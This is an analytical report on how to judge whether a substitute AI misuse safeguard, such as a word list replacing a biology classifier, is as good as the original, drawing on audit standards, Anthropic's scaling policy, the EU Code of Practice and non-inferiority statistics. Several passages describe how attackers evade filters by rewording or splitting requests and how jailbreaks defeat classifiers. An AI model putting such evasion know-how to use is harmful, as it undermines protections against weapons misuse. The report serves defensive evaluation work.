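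Whether a control relies on a person is one of the factors. The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk if the company properly controls who can change and run its software. Auditors can test a fully automated control once and, in later years, just confirm that nobody has altered it. A word list would rank above staff who read logs on this factor. But automation only makes a control more likely to run as designed, and a badly designed list misses the same disguised request every time.

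Under the standard, auditors also need less evidence to conclude that a control does not work than to conclude that it does. A few disguised requests that get past the word list could be enough to reject it, but blocking a few would be very little evidence that it works. Auditors may use tests by the company's own staff, but not by people with low objectivity, however competent, which would probably exclude tests by the engineers who wrote the list.

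### How well auditors apply the test

There is little research on how auditors judge compensating controls. *Audit Partner Evaluation of Compensating Controls* (Gramling, O'Donnell and Vandervelde, 2010) reports an experiment in which 90 audit partners judged how precise a compensating control had to be and how much testing it needed. When they knew that the company had a material weakness unrelated to the control, they preferred a more precise control and required more testing. Information about the company's overall inherent risk, which is the risk of error before any controls, did not affect their judgements.

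The extra testing is easy to defend, since a company that has let one control fail may have neglected others. The demand for greater precision is harder to justify, because an unrelated weakness does not change how large an error must be to be material. The researchers were looking for a halo effect, in which a general impression influences a specific judgement, and the result is consistent with one. The experiment measured what partners demanded, not how often they were right. The result is still a good reason for an AI host and its assessor to set the required detection rate before the assessor forms an opinion of the company.

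Inspection findings are closer to actual practice. The PCAOB's (2026) report on its 2025 inspection of the audit firm KPMG describes an industrial company whose staff compared the cost of long-lived assets with budgeted amounts, much like the controller in the example. KPMG relied on this review without evaluating how the reviewer investigated variances. It also did nothing "beyond inquiry" to determine whether a control covered the accuracy and completeness of the reports used in the review. At a healthcare company, KPMG similarly failed to evaluate a review of differences between actual and standard costs.

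In both cases, the inspectors found that the auditor had not tested the review well enough to know whether it worked, not that the company's threshold was too high. Without knowing whether a review works, an auditor cannot judge its precision either. In another case, a lender used an internal team to check the risk ratings of its loans, and KPMG did not take into account that the team had not finished the year's planned reviews. The same gap could arise at a host that relies on log review if an assessor examined the reading procedure but never asked how many of the selected conversations staff had read.

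The report also criticized KPMG's testing of automated controls. One company used software to load and extract customer usage data, and KPMG did not test how the software was configured or programmed, or find other adequate evidence that it worked. AS 2201 accounted for 15 of the 21 citations of auditing standards in the report's most serious category, which covers audits where the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion.

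Across all the firms inspected, the share of audits in that category fell from 38% in 2024 to 23% in 2025, according to Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026). At the four largest US firms it fell from 20% to 8%. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions the second figure because one would expect improvement to slow as the rate approaches zero, but it sped up. PCAOB chairman Demetrios Logothetis has said the board is still working to identify the causes.

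These rates cover all audit work, so they cannot show how often auditors misjudge compensating controls. Inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky, and for 2024 they expected serious findings in about 37% of those, compared with 19% of the audits they picked at random. A finding concerns the auditor's evidence, and *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the audit profession's own association (the CAQ), points out that it does not necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. Even so, trained auditors with a written standard and a regulator checking their files often fail to gather enough evidence, and few assessors of AI safeguards have any of these advantages.

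### Where the comparison with AI misuse weakens

Most accounting errors are accidents. A clerk who enters an invoice twice is not choosing the amount to stay below the controller's threshold, so an auditor can learn a good deal from how a control handled ordinary transactions. But the host's record with ordinary customers provides almost no evidence of how the filter would handle someone who keeps rewording a request to get past it.

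AS 2201 warns that controls are usually more likely to miss fraud than error, and that people can get around them through collusion or management override. An employee who knows about the $500,000 threshold can split a theft into smaller amounts, much as an attacker can split a request. But the people who could falsify a company's accounts are mostly its own staff and managers, whom it can identify, while a host that sells access to the public faces attackers it has never met, who can share a method that works. Auditors also rely on automated controls that nobody has altered, but an unchanged word list becomes less effective as users learn what is on it.

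The other difference is that an auditor can add up errors in dollars and compare the total with $200,000, but harm from dangerous knowledge has no such unit. Ten trivial answers may do no harm together, while a single answer may supply the step that an attacker could not work out alone. To use the precision test, the hosting company would first have to write down the smallest piece of help that counts as material, such as correctly describing any one of a list of withheld laboratory steps. An auditor's threshold has to reflect what matters to investors, and a regulator can challenge it. If nobody outside the hosting company sets or reviews its threshold, the company can choose one that its word list already meets.

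## Where AI companies and regulators allow substitutes

AI developers mostly set such thresholds themselves, in safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test their models for and the safeguards they will use once a model has them. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar. The European Commission has published a Code of Practice for developers of the most advanced models. Anthropic's policy and the Code both let a developer replace one safeguard with another, but they require different proof.

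### Interim measures and trusted users

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, which took effect on 14 May 2025, grouped safeguards into levels. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon needed the third level, ASL-3. The ASL-3 deployment standard had seven criteria, including several layers of defence, red-teaming, quick repair of any breach and continued monitoring.

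If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic could not implement them immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) could approve interim measures. These had to provide "the same level of assurance as the relevant ASL-3 Standard" but be faster or simpler to put in place. Anthropic's examples were blocking the model's responses, switching to a less capable model for one subject, and making automated monitoring more sensitive.

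In all three examples, the substitute keeps the protection but loses some usefulness. The hosting company could do the same by sending every biology question to a model that knows little biology. The vet who asks about anthrax would get a poor answer, but so would an attacker, if the software recognised a disguised question as biology. The clause therefore allows more false positives as long as protection does not fall. If several measures were safe enough, Anthropic was to choose the one that changed its customers' experience least.

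"Assurance" can mean how much protection a control gives or how confident people can be in that protection. An interim measure might block as many attacks as the control it replaces, but nobody will have tested it for as long. The clause did not specify which meaning applied or prescribe a test. For the full ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic had to write a report making the case for them and re-approve them at least once a year. For interim measures, the two executives only had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

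The clause also set no time limit on interim measures. When it first appeared, in October 2024, a critic pointed out that Anthropic could run a model on them more or less indefinitely, and that the policy had no plan if the full standard proved unachievable. The original 2023 policy was stricter in one respect. If Anthropic discovered it had underestimated a model already on sale, it would stop offering the model to new customers while it looked for serious risks.

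Anthropic did not answer the objection in its changelogs, and version 2.2 still set no time limit on interim measures. An expiry date would have forced executives to re-examine the measures they had approved, which matters when attackers keep learning. One could argue that the measures can last indefinitely if they really give the same assurance, and the policy required Anthropic to replace the model with a less capable one if they did not. However, the same executives would have had to decide that the measures were inadequate.

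The policy also let Anthropic give trusted users a model with reduced safeguards, but Anthropic first had to "demonstrate that an alternative set of controls will provide equivalent levels of assurance". These controls could combine user vetting, secure access, monitoring, stored logs and an incident response plan. In plans from October 2024, still in its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), the company used the auditors' term "compensating control" for such vetting.

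This clause required more proof than the one on interim measures because it was one of the seven criteria, which were subject to the written report and yearly re-approval. But equivalence is harder to demonstrate here, because a classifier checks requests and vetting checks the people making them. A tester cannot run both on the same hundred harmful attempts and compare detection rates, and would have to estimate how many dangerous people get through the vetting. Anthropic's reliance on vendors to screen its contractors shows how that estimate can go wrong.

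Of the seven criteria, the one closest to the hosting company's case covered models running in a partner's environment "that may have a different set of safeguards". Anthropic had to document how these models would still meet the other criteria. Under such a policy, the developer would have to explain how a model protected only by a word list could withstand red-teaming, which it could not do convincingly.

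### What version 3.4 promises instead

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and dropped the clause on interim measures and the criterion on partners' environments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the newest version when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

Anthropic now promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that can help people who have basic training make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". The details may change, but Anthropic says it will keep "equally or more robust measures over time".

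This promise is easier to test than "the same level of assurance" because it names a control to compare with, and Anthropic has published red-teaming results for that control. But the policy does not specify which attacks to use or what score to reach, and the choice of attacks could decide the result. Suppose a new classifier stops every jailbreak known in early 2025 but fails against one discovered last month. If the first classifiers would also have failed against the recent jailbreak, Anthropic could call the new one equally robust, although it protects less well today than the first ones did when they were new.

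Anthropic also has some freedom to change safeguards before explaining the changes. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing its safeguards and the remaining risk. Between reports, it must either keep to the safeguards it described or track noteworthy changes and report them, generally in the next report. It should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk, but the policy explicitly exempts temporary changes from this. Anthropic might therefore be able to run a weaker filter for six weeks without first showing that it was equivalent, as long as it reported the change afterwards. Its promise of equally robust measures "over time" may not rule this out either.

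Anthropic moved away from fixed requirements because it found that listing specific controls for future models was "overly rigid". It now prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue about the level of risk. This is sensible while the technology changes quickly, but it gives assessors a different question to answer. If a policy requires a classifier, an assessor can ask whether a word list is as good. But if the policy requires only a strong argument that the risk is low, there is no original control to compare the word list with, so the assessor has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

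Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, then share it with the board and the Trust. Outside review, like that done by the evaluation group METR, is required only if the Trust requests it or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that could automate AI research. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. That party could confirm that Anthropic had reported a change of filter, but it would not judge whether the new filter was as good as the old one.

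Williams and Freund object that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. But they came to view the rewrite of its policy more favourably, because they think honest limits are better than commitments a company will not keep. They add that Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards, and that the older commitments were weaker than they looked. From its second version, the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without "equivalent" ones. Anthropic would have had to judge whether a rival's safeguards were equivalent, probably with little access to them.

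Anthropic has since made one comparison of the kind that its policy leaves undefined, though it compared ways of testing safeguards rather than safeguards themselves. The company pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, and it wanted an internal method that "matches or exceeds" all of them together. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated red-teaming system, compared it with the rewards programmes run against its biological weapons classifiers from April to September 2026, and counted the goal as met on 6 October.

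The goal specified in advance what Anthropic would compare, which the policy does not do for classifiers. To succeed, the internal findings had to be "more substantial in aggregate" than the outsiders'. A system could meet that standard by finding many serious jailbreaks and still miss a type that only the outsiders found. Anthropic would then lose some protection if it stopped paying the outsiders because of the result.

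### Less advanced measures and equal outcomes in the EU Code

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. These companies can use the Code of Practice to comply. The independent experts who led its drafting assumed that its safety chapter, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. The chapter covers models, not the products that others build on them, so the hosting company would normally fall outside it. The developer would still have to choose safeguards that suit how it distributes the model, including through other companies that host it.

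The chapter opens with recitals, which state principles. The commitments and measures that follow set out what signatories agree to do. Three of the recitals are relevant to substitutes.

Recital (a) recognises that developers will often need at least the state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. They may use something less advanced if it can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk. A developer with a weak model might manage this with a simple test showing that the model has less biology information than a textbook, but a word list could hardly do this for a capable model.

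Recital (f) comes closer to a rule on equivalence. If developers can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by other, more efficient means, their methods should be recognised as advances in the state of the art. This would favour a classifier that caught just as many attempts at a fortieth of the cost. It would not help a host whose filter was much cheaper but slightly worse, because outcomes must be at least equal. The recital does not explain how to demonstrate an outcome.

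Recital (h) calls for simpler ways for smaller companies to comply. The measures allow them less detailed reports and lighter management structures, and offer help from the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. A small company that uses these concessions still needs safeguards that withstand attack.

The Code's one binding clause on substitutes, Measure 6.2, concerns protection against model theft. It lets a signatory depart from the listed security measures if its alternatives achieve the same objectives. For example, one objective is to prevent unauthorised copying of a model to unmanaged devices, and the Code lists access management and alerts for this purpose. A company could use another technique if it explained to the AI Office in writing how the technique prevents such copying. This resembles the customized approach in payment security, except that the clause does not require an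 assessor to devise a test for each alternative.

The Code gives only examples of safeguards against misuse, such as filtering inputs and outputs or limiting access to vetted users. A developer that chooses a word list over a classifier therefore does not violate any listed requirement, but it must show that its safeguards are appropriate and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for instance against jailbreaks.

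Appendix 3.3 sets out how to test this. The more a developer's judgment that the risk is acceptable relies on a safeguard, the broader and deeper the testing has to be. Developers must consider how far the safeguard works as planned, how far people have got around it or disabled it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change.

Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe to sell only because a word list blocks dangerous biology requests. The list needs the most thorough testing because the whole argument depends on it. Confirming that the software matches every listed word would be only part of that testing. The developer would also need testers who write requests without those words, and an estimate of how quickly users will learn to do the same. These instructions are better than any in Anthropic's clauses, but they don't include a pass mark or a comparison with the safeguard the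 developer used before.

The Code is also stricter than Anthropic's policy about timing. Before release, a developer must send the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable, and it must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the update and a new risk assessment before releasing the changed model. Under the Code, a model with different safeguards is a different version, so replacing a classifier with a word list would probably count as such a change.

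### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Appendix 2.2 contains the Code's most detailed test of similarity, and a reader could easily mistake it for a test of substitute controls. It compares one model with another. A developer whose new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model can skip some of the work, including independent outside evaluation. The new model has to meet three conditions:

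- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm in question.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and the developer has no other reason to expect one.

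A lower score counts as safer because a model with less knowledge of biology can give an attacker less help. If a developer only replaces a model's classifier with a word list, the benchmark scores stay the same because the model's knowledge hasn't changed, so the second condition would not test the new filter. The change would count under the third condition as a reason to deny that the two versions are similarly safe.

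Parts of the method would still work for controls. The developer names a reference model, runs the same tests on both models, and allows a wide safety margin for measurement error and missing information. If the reference model later loses its accepted status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. A host could agree that its verdict on a substitute lapses if the developer's classifier proves weaker than believed. The phrase "no known difference" would need tightening, because a host could meet this standard simply by never testing its word list.

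### The clauses compared

| Clause | Who decides | What evidence | Time limit | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2, interim measures | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Same level of assurance; no set test | None | Board and Trust receive the plan |
| Anthropic 2.2, trusted users | The same two executives | Demonstration of equivalent assurance | Re-approval at least yearly | Board and Trust receive the decision and report |
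| Anthropic 3.4, changed protections | The same two executives | As robust as the first classifiers; no set test | None; reports every three to six months | Board and Trust; outside reviewers in some cases |
| EU Code, recital (a), less advanced measures | Developer | Risk conclusively ruled out | None | AI Office |
| EU Code, recital (f), other means | Developer | Demonstration of equal or better outcomes | None | AI Office, which can request the justification |
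| EU Code, Measure 6.2, security alternatives | Developer | Written justification that the objective is met | None; most capable models generally need a new report every six months | AI Office |
| EU Code, Appendix 3.3, safeguards against misuse | Developer | Tests under attack, in proportion to reliance on the safeguard | As above | AI Office and, usually, independent evaluators |
| EU Code, Appendix 2.2, models only | Developer | Benchmark scores and no known difference that raises risk | Six months to act if the reference model loses its status | AI Office |

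None of these clauses gives a minimum detection rate, a sample size or a numerical margin. The "negligible margin of error" in Appendix 2.2 comes closest, but it applies only to models' benchmark scores. In every row, the developer makes the first decision about its own substitute.

The Code tries to limit the resulting conflict of interest inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the four responsibilities that a developer must assign: overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. A developer can satisfy this part of the Code by following a model arrangement in which the executive who monitors risk management does not also run research or products. Someone other than the head of product would then assess a cheaper filter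 that the head of product proposed.

### Legal force at the end of 2026

The Code of Practice is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by other appropriate methods, so a developer can substitute its own approach for the entire Code. The Act's duties are compulsory either way. They have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

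The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

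The experts who led the drafting had urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. Shortly before enforcement began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. A team of that size can test a few substitutes itself, but it will have to rely on developers' written justifications for most of them.

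## Writing down what the replaced control did

A written justification for a substitute has to start with a description of the original control. The payment-card worksheet requires organisations to state the original control's objective, but two classifiers can share the objective "stop the model from giving help with biological weapons" even if one stops half of all attacks and the other stops nearly all of them. The description also has to say how well the control worked, against whom and under what conditions. It should be detailed enough for a tester who has never used the control to check a substitute against it.

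*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, sets out five steps for developers. They state what their safeguards must achieve, against which attackers and on what assumptions. They then list the safeguards, gather evidence that these are good enough and plan regular reassessments. Finally, they decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement. Developers link the safeguards to risk by arguing in words, deriving the requirement from a harm and then showing that the safeguards meet it.

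The institute also separates safeguards that stop users from getting harmful output, safeguards that keep attackers off the system, and maintenance that keeps both effective. A host that copied the developer's classifier but didn't retrain it regularly, as the developer did, would have left out the maintenance.

### From red-teaming hours to risk

The five steps do not specify what to measure or what result is enough. The institute takes up both questions in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) offers one answer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes safety cases based on a model's inability to do harm from those based on safeguards.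 Developers need the second kind once a model is able to do harm.

Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer in that position and measure how much its safeguards slow an attacker down. Experts write a set of harmful requests. Red-teamers, who earn more the more they succeed, try to get the requests answered, and the developer plots the number of answers against the hours spent. It then feeds this curve into a model of risk:

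*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds. Safeguards change *p*. If an attacker makes *Q* requests a day, and getting *r* requests past the safeguards takes an extra *E*(*r*) days, then

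*p*<sub>guarded</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unguarded</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

An attacker who evades the classifier can get as far as they would without it, but it takes longer. Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and asks for two a day, which would take 30 days with an unguarded model. If evading the classifier takes another 45 days, the attacker needs 75. If half of all attackers would persist for 30 days but only a tenth for 75, the classifier cuts the number who get all 60 answers by 80%. A word list that took two days to work around would raise the total to 32 days and deter almost nobody. To find how much risk the model adds, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the model from the risk with it.

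Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The model also suits only slow attacks, because an attacker who needs just a few answers may finish before the developer can react. Anthropic argues in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that nobody can yet make confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophe by this route. It instead set a qualitative target of identifying the most likely paths to a weapon and putting significant obstacles in them.

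That objection is weaker when a host compares two controls. The risk under each control is proportional to the number of attempts and the damage from each attempt, so these factors cancel when the host divides one risk by the other. The host still has to estimate how long attackers persist and how long each control delays them, but it can use red-teaming to estimate the delays.

The cancellation fails if the substitute changes how many people attempt an attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits risk into the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. Across nine modelled scenarios, no single factor accounted for most of the risk that AI added. A host should therefore record which factors the old control affected. Vetting reduces the number of attackers, account bans reduce the number of attempts, and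 a classifier mainly lowers the chance of success.

### What the specification has to include

The first entry is the harm the control was meant to prevent, along with what it was not meant to cover. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company's classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, and that its safeguards were meant to prevent sustained help rather than the release of single facts such as the formula for sarin. If the record omits those limits, a host that replaces the classifier with a word list could credit the list for blocking textbook facts that the classifier was never meant to withhold.

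The boundary also determines which test results matter. Anthropic blocked 64.6% of one public set of questions on hazardous knowledge, 72.3% of a virology test and 100% of the prompts from its own trial on planning an attack. It did not aim for 100% on the public sets because their makers had left out the most dangerous material. Matching the 64.6% would therefore not show that a host's substitute is equivalent.

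The next entry describes the attackers and their resources. Clymer and colleagues assume an attacker with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they let red-teamers use anything such a person could, including jailbreaks bought on the black market. If the host leaves this entry blank, its engineers will probably test the list only on blunt requests. An assessor could also make the opposite mistake and reject a substitute because a state laboratory could defeat it, even though the same laboratory might have defeated the original.

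The choice of test also introduces assumptions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes this point about automated tests, expert red-teaming and uplift trials (which compare people with and without access to a model). For example, an automated test that replays old jailbreaks represents an attacker who never invents a new one.

The specification should also list everything the control examined. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists user queries, replies, conversation history, past interactions and the model's internal activations among the things a control might examine. If the host omits this entry, a filter that checks only the user's messages can be mistaken for an equivalent of one that also checked the replies. The entry should state which languages the control covered and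 whether it covered images, since an English word list won't match a question in Portuguese, and a filter that reads only typed text will miss a photographed page. It should also give the share of traffic covered, because a control that skips one customer platform protects nothing there.

Timing needs its own entry because two controls with the same detection rate can act hours apart. Cunningham and colleagues' classifier checks the reply in batches while the model is still writing it. If the specification records only "detects 95% of attacks", a nightly scan that detects 95% will look equivalent, even though the scan is a detective control and the classifier is a preventive one.

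The response to a detection can matter as much as the detection itself. The Frontier Model Forum lists blocking or changing the reply, ending the session, sending the conversation to a human reviewer and, in severe cases, notifying the police. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes another option, passing the request to a less capable model.

Suppose a control has a 95% chance of blocking each attempt, independently of the others. An attacker who can retry freely has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 tries. If the host closes the account after three blocked attempts, the chance falls to 14% per account. A substitute that blocks just as often but never closes accounts is therefore much weaker. Clymer and colleagues include bans in their measurements by letting red-teamers continue after a bannable offence, but adding the time a real attacker would need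 to get a new account.

The host should record both the classifier's detection rate and its false-positive rate. The detection rate is needed for any comparison, but a filter that blocks every biology question could match the classifier on that rate alone. For each rate, the host should also record the test set, the threshold and whether the rate is per message, conversation or attacker. An operator can measure false positives with a shadow deployment, which runs a classifier on live traffic without letting it block anything. Cunningham and colleagues measured their 0.05% false-positive rate this way, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's first system.

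A detection rate does not show how serious the misses are. Two controls may each miss 5% of attacks, but one may miss unusual, unrelated attacks while the other misses a single method that anyone can find online and use for every question. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring a jailbreak by how much ability it gives the attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. The host can apply these criteria to the misses and record how much effort they took. In a public challenge on chemical weapons, 339 people got past Anthropic's classifiers on the first question, but only four answered all eight, after an average of 50 hours.

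Those results came from earlier classifiers. Anthropic warned that the ones it deployed might be less robust because they were smaller and set to raise fewer false alarms. In August 2026 it updated Fable 5's biology classifier, cutting the number of switches to the weaker model by about 85%, and it later adjusted its safeguards again for Fable 5.1. If the specification does not give a version and a date, the host may measure its substitute against a classifier that the developer no longer uses.

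The last entry records how anyone would notice that the control had stopped working. If the host's word list failed to load after an update, customers wouldn't complain, because they would see fewer refusals. Anthropic pays for jailbreaks, runs offline classifiers, and hires firms to watch black markets for ways past its safeguards. If it learns of a change that could undermine its case, the executive responsible must investigate and act within 30 days. Anthropic also considers an outage in which the model keeps answering harmful questions worse than a period when a universal jailbreak is in circulation.

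In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a jailbreak that defeated all safeguards took three months to push risk over the limit, so a developer that reacted within one month stayed below it. A host that took four months to notice the jailbreak would exceed the limit, even if its filter had matched the original on the day of the test.

### The hosting company's specification

The figures for the invented hosting company are also invented, and they stay the same from here on. The host handles 200,000 conversations a day. The developer's classifier stops 95% of test attacks before the answer is complete and wrongly refuses 0.1% of ordinary traffic, which would be 200 conversations a day at the host's volume. The host employs four reviewers who can together read 2,000 conversations a day, or 1% of the total. The reviewers are not in the specification because they would be part of a substitute.

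| Item | Replaced classifier | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Biology classifier as of 1 September 2026, at its normal threshold | Developer's documentation |
| Harm | Sustained, practical help with making or using a biological weapon; single textbook facts are out of scope | Developer's policy |
| Attackers | People with basic science training, under $30,000 and several months; they can find or buy jailbreaks but have no inside access | Developer's policy |
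| What it examines | The whole conversation, including replies, in every language the service supports; text and images; all traffic | Developer's documentation |
| When it acts | While the model is writing, before the answer is complete | Developer's test |
| After a detection | Stops the reply; suspends the account after three detections in a month | Developer's documentation |
| Detection rate | 95% of test attacks, each counted as one conversation | Developer's test |
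| Effort to evade | Unknown | No figure available |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% of ordinary conversations, or 200 a day | Developer's test, scaled to the host's traffic |
| Noticing failure | Hourly test messages that it should block; the model stops answering if the classifier is down; rewards for reported jailbreaks | Developer's documentation |

The third column shows an assessor how much relies on the developer's claims alone. The host should leave "Unknown" in the table rather than guess, because Clymer and colleagues' model depends most on effort to evade.

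### When the original's performance is secret or unknown

Developers have good reason to keep some of these entries secret, because a list of what a classifier misses would help attackers. The AI Security Institute accepts that developers need not share every detail with everyone involved, and suggests that they show their justification to relevant outsiders and publish a redacted version. Secrecy still leaves gaps in a host's record. When Anthropic announced its 85% cut in false alarms and other fallbacks, it said the new classifier still generally caught harmful content, but it gave no detection rate before or after the change.

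The best remedy is a tester whom both sides trust. After Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier, and researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the CAISI researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. A host would need a more exact result, because two strong controls can still differ. The tester could run the classifier and the substitute on the same undisclosed attacks and release only the difference between their detection rates.

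If the developer will not cooperate that far, it may still let the host send test attacks to its public service. These tests would measure the classifier and the model's own refusals together, so the host would have to test its own service with the model and the substitute combined.

A host can also assume that the original control caught every attack. If the agreed margin is three percentage points, a substitute that catches at least 97% of attacks on a sound test is close enough to any original, because no control can catch more than 100%. This standard is so strict that the developer's own classifier, at 95%, would fail it. But it lets the host prove its claim without knowing the original's secret catch rate, and it gives the developer's customers a reason to ask for that rate.

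Sometimes nobody measured the original control before switching it off. Its logs will show what it blocked but not what it missed. If the software still exists, the host can run it again on new test attacks. If the software is gone and the substitute can't meet the harsher standard, the host has to drop the claim of equivalence and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Borrowing a rate from a similar control is unsafe. On one set of jailbreaks from outside testers, Anthropic's earlier system blocked 93.1%, and the version Anthropic was preparing for release blocked 98.3%. If a host were replacing the newer version but used the earlier system's rate, it would set its target more than five percentage points too low.

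## Designing a test that can show the substitute is not materially worse

The developer's 95% figure comes from a limited number of test attacks, as will any figure for a substitute. A different set of attacks might have given 94% or 96%. Any comparison of two controls therefore has to allow for chance, and the usual statistical test for a difference does so in a way that favours the substitute.

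Suppose a vendor offers the hosting company a classifier that looks far better than the company's current word list. A tester whom both the company and the developer trust runs the vendor's classifier and the developer's classifier on the same attacks.

### Why "no significant difference" proves very little

The developer's classifier might stop 95 of 100 attacks and the vendor's 88. By a standard significance test, a gap this large would appear about 8% of the time if the two were equally good. That is above the usual 5% cut-off, so the vendor could accurately report "no significant difference", even though its classifier missed 12 attacks and the developer's missed 5. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true gaps that fit the result, runs from 0.7 percentage points in the vendor's favour to 14.7 points against it.

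A finding of no significant difference is easier to get with a smaller test, which gives a vendor that wants this finding a reason to test as little as possible. With 20 attacks, for example, the difference would not be significant even if the substitute missed four and the original missed one.

A conventional *p*-value can count against the hypothesis of no difference but never in favour of it, as Halsey (2025) explains to biologists in *Saying 'no' with confidence*. Treating a non-significant result as evidence of no difference is a common mistake in computing too. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) notes that many papers claim the same accuracy as an older method for less energy or computing power. The seller of a cheap filter makes the same kind of claim. The paper recommends declaring in advance the largest gap that would still count as "the same".

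### The non-inferiority test

Drug researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. When a deadly disease already has an effective treatment, they cannot ethically give patients a placebo, so they compare the new drug with the old one. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, describes the aim as showing that the new drug is "not materially worse".

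The non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the substitute is unacceptably worse, and the substitute passes only if the evidence against that assumption is strong. If *d*<sub>R</sub> and *d*<sub>S</sub> are the true detection rates of the replaced control and the substitute, and *m* is the margin, the two hypotheses are

H<sub>0</sub>: *d*<sub>R</sub> − *d*<sub>S</sub> ≥ *m* (the substitute is worse by the margin or more)

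H<sub>1</sub>: *d*<sub>R</sub> − *d*<sub>S</sub> < *m* (any loss is smaller than the margin)

The tester fixes *m*, runs the attacks, and calculates the two-sided 95% confidence interval for *d*<sub>R</sub> − *d*<sub>S</sub>. If the upper end is below *m*, the substitute is non-inferior. A substitute that is exactly *m* worse has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck (the one-sided error rate).

To show strict equivalence, the tester would also have to rule out that the substitute is better by *m* or more. A host has no reason to mind a better substitute, so it needs only the one-sided test. The FDA warns that a successful non-inferiority trial rarely justifies calling a drug "equivalent" or "similar". After a successful test, a host should likewise report the margin, for example "less than 2 points worse", instead of calling the substitute equivalent.

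The tester also has to decide how many attacks to run. If δ is the substitute's true loss, the number for each control is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [*d*<sub>R</sub>(1 − *d*<sub>R</sub>) + *d*<sub>S</sub>(1 − *d*<sub>S</sub>)] / (*m* − δ)²

The 1.96 comes from the 2.5% error rate, and the 1.28 gives the test 90% power, so a substitute with that true loss passes nine times in ten. If both controls stop 95% of attacks and the margin is 2 points, *n* is about 2,500.

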